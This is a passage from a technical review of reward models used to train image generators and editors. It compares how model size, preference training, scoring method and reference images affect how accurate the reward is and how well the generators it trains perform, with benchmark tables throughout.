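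Preference training can make up for a large difference in size. HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The untuned 7B model scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, and the untuned 72B model from the same family scored 59.1%. Even PickScore, a small CLIP-based model from 2023, scored 58.6%, about the same as Gemma 3 27B. But Hu and colleagues found that most preference-trained models did worse than Qwen3-VL-32B. They suggest that many had learned from the output of old generators and generalized poorly to new ones.

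All these averages obscure lower accuracy on pairs of images from the same generator, which matters for training. Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people 59.1% of the time on these pairs, against 71.0% when the images came from different generators. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 70.4% and 79.7%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for GRPO and best-of-N selection, which only compare images from one generator. The benchmark is still a useful guide to selection. When Hu and colleagues had seven judges each choose the best of eight outputs, the judges' benchmark accuracy correlated strongly (above 0.8) with the quality of their choices.

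### How preference training can damage a judge

A larger VLM usually perceives images more accurately, but the reward model built from it may not keep that ability. Su and colleagues tested this by giving reward models one image and two prompts, one correct and one slightly wrong, and checking whether the correct prompt got the higher score. The usual comparison uses one prompt and two images. Keeping the image the same prevents its beauty from influencing the result.

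The test is built from existing benchmarks. Winoground uses captions that contain the same things in a different arrangement, such as a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. Others cover counting, positions, and captions with an object or attribute added, replaced or swapped. On WhatsUp, which tests where objects are, four older scorers (CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2) got between 49% and 52%, while guessing would give 50%.

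HPSv3 did much better than that on positions, but worse than the untuned VLM it was built on. Su and colleagues used that VLM's probability of "Yes" as its score.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | HPSv3 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageReward's test set) | 56.6 | 66.8 | +10.2 |
| Average of visual tests | 89.4 | 76.5 | −12.9 |
| Winoground | 83.4 | 66.9 | −16.6 |
| Swapped objects or attributes | 95.7 | 72.1 | −23.5 |
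| Positions (WhatsUp) | 97.0 | 85.9 | −11.0 |
| Counting (CV-Count) | 70.5 | 62.7 | −7.8 |

On captions with swapped attributes, HPSv3 even scored lower than the much smaller ImageReward, which reached 83.9%. HPSv3 was trained on roughly ten times as many preference pairs, so a larger set of ordinary preference data didn't prevent the problem.

Su and colleagues attribute this to the preference pairs. The two images in a pair usually differ in style, sharpness and visible flaws as well as in how well they fit the prompt, so a model can often pick the winner from its looks alone, without counting anything. They tried three standard remedies on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 VLM. Models trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, kept slightly more visual skill but lost some preference accuracy, as did models with fewer layers trained. None of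 the three remedies came close to preserving the untuned model's visual skill.

Merging, which averages the weights of the original and tuned models, worked no better, although it often recovers lost abilities in other settings. The merged models scored lower on the visual tests than linear interpolation between the two models' scores would predict, and they did worst when they were mostly the untuned model. The tuned model without merging still had the best preference accuracy. The remaining remedy was to train the probability of "Yes" directly, which preserved most of the visual skill but lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points. Early in training, a model tuned this way did almost as well on the visual tests as the untuned one, and its scores declined only mildly afterwards.

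The backbone may have kept its visual abilities despite these results. The models with a scoring layer did worst on the visual tests early in training, when their weights had changed least. Su and colleagues take this as evidence against simple overfitting, but it could also be because the scoring layer starts from random values and has to learn to use the backbone's features. If preference pairs rarely require counting, the layer may never learn to use the backbone's ability to count. That would also explain why the mostly untuned merged models did badly, since their scoring layer had been trained on different features. Freezing the tuned backbone and training a new layer on visual questions alone would test this explanation.

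The fixed-image test may also exaggerate the damage, because it compares scores between prompts and ordinary preference training doesn't make those scores comparable. Each preference pair shares a prompt, so adding 5 points to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Such an offset between prompts would lower the test result but do no harm in GRPO or best-of-N selection, where every candidate has the same prompt.

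### Pairs with one image and two prompts

CrossPairs, the method that Su and colleagues propose, uses the same kind of pair for training. They split the reward into the average score an image would get over all prompts, $\bar r(x)$, and the part that depends on how the image fits this prompt, $\tilde r(x,y)$. For an ordinary pair, the difference that goes into the Bradley-Terry loss is then

$$r(x^w,y)-r(x^l,y) = \big[\bar r(x^w)-\bar r(x^l)\big] + \big[\tilde r(x^w,y)-\tilde r(x^l,y)\big]$$

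Training can raise this difference through either bracket, and the first one has nothing to do with the prompt. With one image $x$, a correct prompt $y^w$ and a wrong prompt $y^l$, the image's average score cancels:

$$r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l) = \tilde r(x,y^w)-\tilde r(x,y^l)$$

Suppose a reward model can't count, and the prompt asks for four dogs. The preferred image has four dogs and is also prettier, so the model scores it 1.0 higher on looks alone. The loss is then 0.31, and its gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.27, out of a maximum of 1. Training can lower the loss further by giving looks more weight. Now suppose the model is given the image with four dogs and the captions "four dogs" and "five dogs". It scores both the same, so the loss is 0.69 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.5. Because the image is the same, training can lower the loss only by changing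 how the model relates the caption to the image or how it scores captions in general.

That last possibility is a gap in the argument, because a model could learn that certain captions sound wrong whatever the image shows, and an offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't cancel here. Su and colleagues reduced the risk by making wrong captions that sound as natural as the right ones. They changed counts by one, swapped colours between objects, and turned "left" into "right". The final training set had 37,444 pairs with these altered captions and 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's data.

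Adding the new pairs left the 2B model's preference accuracy at 66.3% and raised its average on the visual tests from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost exactly the untuned model's score. Its counting score ended up well above the untuned model's, but its score on one test of spatial relations fell further, from 78.9% to 74.5%. With a different backbone, SmolVLM2, preference training lowered the visual average from 76.1% to 69.4%, and CrossPairs raised it to 73.6%.

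The alignment section of MJ-Bench avoids the problem of comparing scores between prompts, because people chose between two generated images for the same prompt. CrossPairs raised the 2B model's accuracy on this section from 62.4% to 68.0%, and its accuracy on counting from 66.1% to 75.0%. The model without CrossPairs had therefore been missing real errors in the images, not just adding a different offset to its scores for each prompt.

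The format of the pairs explains only part of the gain. When Su and colleagues trained on the same visual data in the form of ordinary questions and answers, alongside the preference pairs, the visual average reached 82.2%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from training on this kind of data, regardless of its format.

The 2B model beat the larger HPSv3 at choosing images. Su and colleagues generated 50 images for each GenEval prompt and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. With the fast generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of the 2B model's choices passed GenEval's checks, compared with 62.4% of HPSv3's. With FLUX.1-schnell, the figures were 78.1% and 75.5%, and plain CLIP did about the same as HPSv3, at 75.7%. When there were four candidates per prompt, the reward models had less to choose from, so the FLUX.1-schnell difference was within sampling noise.

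CrossPairs mattered more in training than in selection. Su and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reinforcement learning method called DiffusionNFT. The generator's GenEval accuracy rose to 61.5% after 50 rounds with the CrossPairs model as the reward, but fell from about 46% to 39% with the same 2B model trained only on ordinary preference pairs. The two reward models had identical accuracy on ImageReward's test set, so those results could not have predicted the difference.

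GenEval tests counts, colours and positions, exactly the skills that the CrossPairs data trains, so these results don't show that the 2B model is a better judge of images in general. On human preferences, the two models were nearly equal, at 66.3% and 66.8%. Their backbones come from different generations and their training data differs, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. They also didn't vary the size of the backbone. HPSv3 lost more visual skill than the 2B model, 12.9 points against 7.0, but its training differed in too many ways to tell whether larger models are more or less prone to this loss.

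### How the score leaves the model

A large backbone can also judge badly because of how the developer turns its output into a number. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% over the four tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2 when it answered as a judge, but 59.9% when a probe, a small trained scorer attached to it, produced the rating. This 4.7-point drop is almost as large as the 5.3-point gap Hu and colleagues measured between the averages of Qwen3-VL-32B (64.6%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (59.3%).

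Whether size helps can depend on whether the model compares two images directly or rates them one at a time. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B beat the 8B model 64.1% to 59.4% in direct comparisons, but the 8B model led 26.5% to 22.4% when each image was rated separately. Scores that far below 50% suggest that the models gave many pairs the same rating and that ties counted as errors. A second set of figures, apparently adjusted for ties, still put the 8B model ahead, 58.0% to 56.9%. The 32B model kept its lead on pairs from two other datasets, so size can help with single ratings, but less reliably. Single ratings are also hard for newer models. In *VIEScore2* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra reached only 61.4% on the benchmark's text-to-image pairs when it rated images individually.

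Lian and colleagues compared ways of getting a score from one backbone after preference training. The score can come from a linear layer that takes the features at the last token, from the model's output for the word "yes", much as in Wu and colleagues' method, or from the features at a special token added for scoring. Lian and colleagues' own design, hierarchical progressive query attention (HPQA), uses several layers. A learned query picks out information from an early layer, the result is used to query a later one, and this continues to the end of the network. HPQA is meant to combine visual detail from earlier layers with meaning from later ones.

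| Scoring method | Physics and deformity, in-domain (%) | Physics and deformity, out-of-domain (%) | Text alignment, in-domain (%) | Text alignment, out-of-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 74.69 | 78.66 | 72.41 | 31.92 |
| "Yes" token | 75.43 | 78.46 | 71.56 | 31.37 |
| Special token | 75.91 | 73.61 | 76.25 | 58.38 |
| HPQA | 78.48 | 80.08 | 79.02 | 60.25 |

On text alignment, the "yes" scores collapsed into a few distinct values, so many passing and failing videos received the same score. These ties, rather than a preference for the wrong videos, explain how accuracy could drop to 31%, well below guessing. They would be especially harmful in GRPO, which depends on score differences within a group.

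The linear layer failed in the same way, so the collapse isn't specific to the word "yes". It also depended on the backbone. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the "yes" score worked normally on text alignment and reached 55.3% out-of-domain, about a point below the best version of HPQA. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it collapsed on both tasks. Lian and colleagues don't explain why one backbone collapses and another doesn't, and Wu and colleagues' out-of-domain accuracies show no sign of the problem.

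In-domain tests can miss the failure completely. On physics and deformity, the "yes" score with Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 75.5% accurate in-domain, more accurate than any version of HPQA that Lian and colleagues tried on that backbone. On videos from other generators, its accuracy was 40.8%, while the HPQA versions scored between 74% and 77%.

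## Does a larger reward model train a better generator?

Wu and colleagues found that generators improved as the reward model grew to 26 billion parameters. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), which shares two authors with that study, tested reward models of up to 235 billion parameters and found no steady improvement. It trained one image generator with each of nine VLMs as the reward model, and the largest VLM led to slightly worse results than one with 8 billion parameters. These VLMs had no preference training, though, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

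### Reading the prompt back from the image

Their reward, SpectraReward, doesn't ask the VLM for an opinion. The VLM receives the generated image and then the prompt, as if the prompt were a caption it had to write. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the reward uses the probability of the token that really comes next in the prompt. The VLM always continues from the real prompt, not from its own guesses, so a single pass gives the probabilities for all tokens. The reward is their average logarithm:

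$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p\,(y_{t+1}\mid y_{\le t},\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ is the prompt, which has $T$ tokens.

For the prompt "a photo of two cats" and an image of two cats, the VLM might give "photo", "of", "two" and "cats" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The reward is the average of their logarithms, about −0.35. If the image showed five cats, the probability of "two" might drop to 0.1 while the others stayed the same, lowering the reward to about −0.80. Huang and colleagues saw this pattern with real images. Showing five cats instead of two mainly lowered the probability of "Two", and replacing a guitar with a chair sharply lowered that of "guitar".

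Some words are easy to guess without looking at the image at all. "Of" is likely after "a photo" whatever the picture shows, so a prompt made of common phrases gets a higher reward than an unusual one. A developer could correct for this by subtracting the prompt's log-probability without the image, but in group-relative training that changes nothing. All images in a group share one prompt, so the correction is the same constant $c$ for each of them:

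$$(r_i-c)-\text{mean}(r_1-c,\dots,r_G-c)=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every image keeps its advantage. The correction would matter only for comparing images made from different prompts.

This argument applies only to the part of the language prior that is the same for every image. The prior can also make the VLM less sensitive to what the image shows. If the prompt asks for a red stop sign and the image shows a blue one, a VLM that relies heavily on its language prior may still give "red" a high probability, so the mistake lowers the reward only slightly.

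The reward also doesn't account for details the prompt leaves out. Huang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", which implies steam without mentioning it. They add that the reward doesn't directly target beauty or safety. Their experiments, like Wu and colleagues' image experiments, mainly test whether the image fits the prompt.

### Nine reward models for one generator

Most of their experiments used BAGEL as the generator, a unified model that can both interpret and create images. They trained it for 380 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 images per prompt. They used Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), which calculates advantages by comparing images within a group, much as GRPO does, then uses them to weight the generator's ordinary denoising loss.

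Software and language models, not human raters, scored the results. Besides GenEval, the table includes TIIF-Bench, which tests many kinds of instruction in both short and long wordings. All scores are out of 100.

| Reward model for BAGEL | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
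| Gemma 3 12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL's own understanding branch | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Every reward model raised both TIIF-Bench scores, and all but the smallest raised GenEval. Size within a family had no consistent effect. Going from 4B to 12B in the Gemma family raised GenEval by 3.9 points but lowered both TIIF-Bench scores. Using the larger InternVL model raised GenEval by 0.4 points but lowered the TIIF-Bench short-prompt score by 1.9. In the Qwen family, all three scores rose slightly from 8B to 30B, then fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points at 235B. The choice of family made a larger difference. Training with Qwen3-VL 8B produced scores more than 3 points higher on every measure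 than training with InternVL3.5 8B.

The differences among the three Qwen models are too small to rank them with confidence. With the usual four images per GenEval prompt, a score near 88 has a standard error of about 0.7 points. This counts only the randomness in sampling images from a finished generator. A second training run with the same reward model could also give different scores, and the table reports no repeat runs. The 235B model was behind on all three measures, but they all test the same trained generator, so one unlucky run could have lowered them together.

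These scores can easily change for reasons unrelated to how well the reward model judges images. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues normalised the log-probabilities token by token before averaging them. They show algebraically that when all tokens share the same standard deviation, this only multiplies the advantages by a constant, so the ranking of the images stays the same. Yet one such version lowered GenEval from 89.5 to 88.4 and raised the long-prompt score from 84.3 to 85.1. These changes aren't necessarily noise, because rescaling can change how strongly each update acts, but they are about as large as the differences between the Qwen models.

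Huang and colleagues suggest that a VLM's basic ability to describe images may level off at a moderate size, while larger models use more capacity for reasoning and following instructions. The two Gemma 12B models fit this idea. The version without instruction training did better on GenEval and short prompts and equally well on long ones. A proper test would require comparing pretrained-only models at several sizes.

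### Total and active parameters

The three Qwen models also differ in design, so it is unclear what "larger" means. The 8B model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, in which many of each layer's parameters are divided among parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router selects which experts process each token. Both have 128 experts per layer and use 8 per token, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the language models inside them.

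*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that the 30B model's language model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 22 billion active parameters for the 235B model. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs and limits how much information it can store, while the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation it uses per token.

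Sorting the models by active parameters changes the apparent trend:

| Qwen3-VL model | Total | Active | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| 8B | 8B | 8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 235B | 235B | 22B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |

The scores rise and then fall as total parameters increase, but they fall at every step on all three measures as active parameters increase. Neither ordering isolates the effect of size, because one model is dense and the other two are mixture-of-experts models. All three also use the same kind of vision encoder, with about 400 million parameters, so only the language model varies in size, unlike in Wu and colleagues' study.

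*PromptEcho* compared the dense 32B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL as reward models for training Z-Image, an open text-to-image model. *PromptEcho*'s reward is almost the same as SpectraReward, except that the VLM is first prompted to describe the image in detail.

| Reward model for Z-Image | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 86.90 | 84.91 | 83.16 |
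| Qwen3-VL 8B | 77 | 87.15 | 89.08 | 87.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 82 | 87.92 | 88.50 | 88.94 |

DPG-Bench tests long, detailed prompts. The 32B reward model also trained the better generator on a test of 2,000 other detailed prompts, in which Gemini 3 Flash compared each generator's images with those of the untrained Z-Image. The generator trained with the 32B model won 26.8 percentage points more often than it lost, compared with 18.3 for the one trained with the 8B model.

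This is better evidence that size helps than the Qwen results on BAGEL, but the 32B model had an advantage because it wrote the captions used as training prompts. The developers used the same VLM to write the captions and score the images because different VLMs assign high probability to different captions. The 8B model therefore had to score text in another model's style. The 2,000 test prompts came from the same source, which may have exaggerated the 32B model's lead on them. Its 5-point lead on GenEval is more convincing because GenEval's short prompts came from elsewhere. Training the 8B version on captions that the 8B model wrote would show how much of the lead comes from size.

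### Does the reward model need to match the generator?

BAGEL improved most on GenEval when its own understanding branch supplied the reward, a method called Self-SpectraReward. This branch shares its tokenizer, vision encoder and pretraining data with BAGEL's image generator. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes its scores better suited to the images BAGEL produces, even if other VLMs understand images better in general. If so, how well a reward model matches the generator can matter as much as its scale.

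The results on BAGEL give the idea limited support. The understanding branch led Qwen3-VL 30B by 1.2 points on GenEval and 2.1 on the newer GenEval 2, but trailed it slightly on TIIF-Bench and DPG-Bench. BAGEL has separate image encoders for understanding and generation, and the branch can use both. Without the generation encoder's features, which represent the image in the generator's own format, GenEval fell from 89.5 to 87.8, the same as with Qwen3-VL 8B. The lead on GenEval therefore depended on those features, although removing them raised the score on long TIIF-Bench prompts by 0.4 points.

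Huang and colleagues repeated the test with OmniGen2, another unified model. Its understanding branch is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM from an older generation.

| Reward model for OmniGen2 | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | DPG-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.22 | 77.35 | 77.42 | 82.82 | 79.70 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 87.65 | 82.16 | 77.87 | 87.21 | 83.72 |
| OmniGen2's own branch (3B) | 89.05 | 82.11 | 81.31 | 86.92 | 84.85 |

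The small branch scored 1.1 points higher on average, mostly because of long TIIF-Bench prompts. This is stronger support than the BAGEL result, since one wouldn't expect an older 3B model to read images better than a 30B one. The result is less surprising in terms of computation, because the 30B model also uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

The missing test is to swap the branches, using BAGEL's to train OmniGen2 and OmniGen2's to train BAGEL. If the matching hypothesis is right, each generator would do best with its own branch. If one branch did better with both generators, it would simply be the better reward model. A close match could also be harmful, because a reward model with the same weaknesses as the generator may miss the generator's mistakes.

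Large gains are possible without a generator's own branch. Trained with SpectraReward, Z-Image rose from 30.6 to 49.7 on GenEval 2 and Qwen-Image from 32.4 to 60.1. BAGEL, with its own branch, rose from 23.6 to 33.9. The gains aren't directly comparable because the generators started from different levels, and Z-Image and Qwen-Image used a different training algorithm than BAGEL.

*DiT-Reward* (2026) goes further and builds the reward model from the image generator itself, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters. The reward model adds a very small amount of noise to an image, because the network learned from noisy images, and passes it through the network with the prompt. A small added network turns features from four of the layers into a score. Yang, Ma and colleagues trained this reward model on the same mix of human preferences as HPSv3, the VLM-based scorer, then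 used each model to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the images from 1 to 10 at 18 stages of training. GPT-5's overall ratings averaged 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the untuned generator. Gemini's averaged 7.02 with DiT-Reward and 6.61 with HPSv3, compared with 6.53 for the untuned generator. DiT-Reward led at all 18 stages with both judges. The gains were in visual quality, realism and detail, but prompt alignment was about 0.1 points lower on average than with HPSv3. Matching the reward model to the generator therefore didn't bring the same benefit here as in Huang and colleagues' study, where the measured gains were in following the prompt.

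In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a reward model, also called DRM, from the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, removing its last three layers to leave about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on images at many noise levels, so it can score a picture before it is finished. They then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several reward models and used other reward models to rate the results.

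| Reward model and training | Rated by HPSv3 | Rated by PickScore | Rated by ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.95 | 16.76 | 1.01 |
| PickScore, GRPO | 9.64 | 16.94 | 1.14 |
| HPSv3, GRPO | 9.71 | 16.90 | 1.15 |
| DRM, GRPO | 10.07 | 16.95 | 1.14 |
| DRM, separate reward for each step | 10.28 | 17.04 | 1.17 |

Training on DRM raised the HPSv3 score more than training on HPSv3 itself. DRM may give a signal that this generator can learn from more easily, which would fit the matching hypothesis. However, both reward models learned partly from the same preference data, so they may favor the same kinds of images, and the ImageReward scores show almost no difference. No people judged the images in this table. The last row shows a benefit that doesn't depend on matching the reward model to a particular generator. When a reward model can score unfinished images, training can credit the steps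 that helped, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every step the same credit.

Neither study used its reward model to tune an unrelated generator, so they can't separate the effect of matching the reward model to the generator from that of a good backbone. Yang and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes, but only on preference tests. Their 8.1B model scored 67.0% on ImageReward's test set and 77.6% on HPSv3's, while a 2.5B version built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 57.9% and 71.5%. DRM, built from the same Medium network with three fewer layers, scored 64.1% and 74.0%. Differences in training recipe can therefore account for a good part of the apparent effect of size.

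### The reward function made a bigger difference than the backbone

Huang and colleagues also compared three ways of getting a reward from an untrained VLM. The likelihood scores below are identical to Self-SpectraReward's, so the VLM was apparently BAGEL's own branch.

| Reward function | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Written rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
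| Probability of "yes" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Likelihood of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training on the written ratings made the generator worse on every measure. The best and worst reward functions were 11.8 points apart on GenEval, compared with 1.5 points for the best and worst Qwen models. *PromptEcho* reports a similar contrast with Qwen3-VL 32B. Training Z-Image on scores that Qwen3-VL 32B wrote out raised its GenEval result by only 1 point, and Gemini 3 Flash rated its images slightly worse than those it made before this training.

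Written ratings fail partly because they are coarse. A VLM often gives every image in a group the same rating, so the generator has nothing to learn from. But the probability of "yes" can take any value between 0 and 1, and it still did much worse than the likelihood, possibly because it can be close to 1 for every image in a group. *Uniworld-V2* (2025), which trains image editors with untuned VLMs, describes groups in which every image scores above 0.95, so normalisation mostly amplifies noise. The likelihood also measures the image against every word of the prompt, whereas a single "yes" summarises the whole comparison.

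The training algorithm mattered too. With Self-SpectraReward as the reward, BAGEL scored 85.3 on GenEval after Flow-GRPO and 89.5 after AWM. DVReward, an earlier method that breaks the prompt into questions for a VLM to answer, scored 85.0 with its original algorithm and 88.0 with AWM. When both used AWM, Self-SpectraReward led DVReward by only 1.5 points on GenEval.

### What an untrained reward can show about a trained one

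Wu and colleagues' reward model also outputs the probability of "yes", but only after training on human preferences. Without such training, this kind of score barely helped BAGEL, so much of the reward model's usefulness probably comes from the preference pairs. A larger model may learn more from those pairs, but Huang and colleagues couldn't detect this because they kept their VLMs frozen. They did try two preference-trained scorers, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, but BAGEL's GenEval score ended slightly below where it started. Those runs used the algorithm from the DVReward work instead of AWM, and each scorer came in only one size.

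The two studies also cover different ranges of reward model size. Huang and colleagues' smallest VLM had 4 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues saw their largest single gain, for Seedream, between 2 and 4 billion. The training methods also differ, since ReFL uses the reward's gradient and AWM needs only scores. A larger reward model could give a better gradient without ranking a group of images any better.

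*Read It Back* shows that a larger VLM is not always a better reward model. Moving from 8B to 14B in the InternVL3.5 family did not improve BAGEL overall, even though InternVL3.5 is a later generation of the backbones that Wu and colleagues used. If Wu and colleagues' finding holds more widely, it holds only for a particular combination of size, preference training and scoring method.

### Larger trained reward models for image editing

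The closest test of larger trained reward models comes from image editing, where the generator changes an existing picture according to an instruction. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to rate edits, using scores from GPT-4.1 as training labels instead of human preferences. The table shows how often each model agreed with experts, on the paper's own benchmark, about which of two edits was better overall.

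| | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL (%) | 43.2 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| EditScore, one rating (%) | 65.9 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| EditScore, average of four ratings (%) | 72.7 | 73.3 | 76.3 |

Accuracy rose with size in every row, but fine-tuning shrank the gap between the 7B and 72B models from 18.9 points to 4.4. Averaging four ratings from the 7B model also worked better than taking one from the 72B model. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties, since the benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the better edit gets a strictly higher score.

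Luo and colleagues compared the 32B and 72B versions of EditScore only on the benchmark and did not train a generator with either. To train OmniGen2 as an editor, they used the 7B version, another version built from Qwen3-VL 8B, and several models that they hadn't fine-tuned. The scores below are from GEdit-Bench, an editing benchmark with a maximum score of 10.

| Reward model for OmniGen2 | GEdit-Bench |
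|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.22 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 6.42 |
| EditScore 7B, average of four ratings | 6.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.73 |
| EditScore from Qwen3-VL 8B, average of four ratings | 6.89 |

Making the untuned model ten times larger added 0.20 points. Fine-tuning the 7B model and averaging its ratings added 0.46, and replacing its backbone with a newer one of similar size added another 0.21. By resampling the test examples, Luo and colleagues estimated the 7B EditScore model's lead over the untuned 72B model at between 0.11 and 0.45 points with 95% confidence, though this again leaves out variation between training runs.

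Untuned VLMs can train an editor more successfully if the developer averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the VLM gives each one. *Uniworld-V2* did this with ratings from 0 to 5. Qwen-Image-Edit's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 7.54 to 7.66 with a 7B reward model and to 7.74 with a 32B one, after the same number of training steps. The gain from size is small, but *EditScore* and *PromptEcho* also found one. All three papers compared dense Qwen models that differed in size by a factor of at least four, and the larger model trained the better generator on most measures.

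Computing time helps explain why Luo and colleagues trained the generator with the 7B version of EditScore. Each training step needs 576 scores, each an average of four ratings. The 7B model took about 18 seconds to produce them on eight H100 processors, a fifth of the roughly 90-second step. At the speeds they measured, the 72B model would need about 180 seconds for the same work. Using it would lengthen the step to more than four minutes, in exchange for a reward model that was 3.6 points more accurate on the benchmark.

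## Do instructions and reference examples make the score more reliable?

Wu and colleagues found that giving the reward model a second image for comparison raised alignment by 0.6 points on Seedream and 1.4 on FLUX. They didn't test whether the written instructions helped. Other studies report larger gains from comparing images and from criteria written for each prompt, but most of them also changed the reward model's training.

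### What the reward model receives

Wu and colleagues use "context" to mean the task instructions, reference image and, in training, written reasoning that the reward model works with in addition to a prompt and one image. In one of their training examples, the prompt is "Inflatable cap in the shape of fruit". Image 1 shows inflatable fruit with holes for wearing, and image 2 shows a watermelon-shaped object that covers the face. The instruction is to decide whether image 2 is better on four criteria (objects, text, style and surroundings), and the correct answer is "no".

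When the reward model trains a generator, image 1 is a reference chosen from up to 16 images that the untuned generator made for the same prompt. It is one of the images that won the most pairwise comparisons with the others. Sixteen images make 120 pairs, but the developer can run these comparisons once per prompt and reuse the result.

### What the reference adds

Wu and colleagues compared three versions of their 8B reward model. The scores are for alignment, out of 100.

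| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Regressive, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Generative, one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Generative, with a reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Replacing the scoring layer with the probability of "yes" added 0.8 points on FLUX and 0.3 on Seedream, and including the reference added another 1.4 on FLUX and 0.6 on Seedream. Seedream had already gained 6.6 of its 7.5 points with the plain regressive model. If all 240 test prompts count equally, one prompt is worth about 0.4 points, so each of the two later gains on Seedream equals roughly one prompt. The paper reports no repeat runs.

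The reference mattered more on FLUX, where the 8B regressive model did no better than the 1B generative model with a reference (70.7). On Seedream, the 8B regressive model beat even the 4B generative model with a reference (80.7 against 79.5). So whether size or the form of the reward matters more depends on the generator.

The last two rows of the table differ in more than the extra image. The model in the last row is asked whether an image is better than another, rather than whether it is good. It also learned to predict "yes" or "no" directly, while the one-image version learned mainly from the Bradley-Terry loss. Either change could account for part of the gain.

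Both generative versions also had task instructions, and the paper reports no experiment without them. Training the same model with only the prompt, the two images and the question would show whether the four criteria have any effect.

### Good and bad references

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how they chose two references per prompt for Seedream.

| References | Alignment |
|---|---|
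| Best two of 16 | 83.6 |
| Best two of 6 | 83.1 |
| Both of 2 | 82.7 |
| Worst two of 16 | 80.6 |

The top score is 2 points higher than the 81.6 in the previous table and equals the paper's score for a reward model trained on written reasoning. This experiment probably used that model, though the paper doesn't say so. Readers therefore can't combine the two tables to work out how much a bad reference lowers the score compared with having none.

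With only two candidates, both become references, so that row shows the result without selection. Choosing the best two of 16 added 0.9 points, and choosing the worst two took away 2.1. A likely reason for the drop is that almost any new image beats a poor reference. If the reward is a probability $p$, its slope with respect to the model's log-odds is $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but about 0.05 at $p=0.95$, so the generator's training signal is only a fifth as strong. The signal could also weaken with good references late in training, once the generator produces better images than the references it made at the start.

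Because the reward model picks its own references, its errors can affect both the choice of reference and the score. A model that overrates glossy pictures may choose a glossy reference, then reward new images for being glossier still. Human raters gave the final scores, so the 3-point gap between the best and worst references suggests that the model's choices were mostly sound. A developer who distrusted them could use unselected references and, on these figures, lose about a point. Having people choose the references would show how many points are lost by leaving the choice to the reward model.

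### Comparing every image with every other

A reference can also come from the images that the generator is making during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, generate a group of images for each prompt, have a reward model compare them in pairs, and use each image's win rate as its reward:

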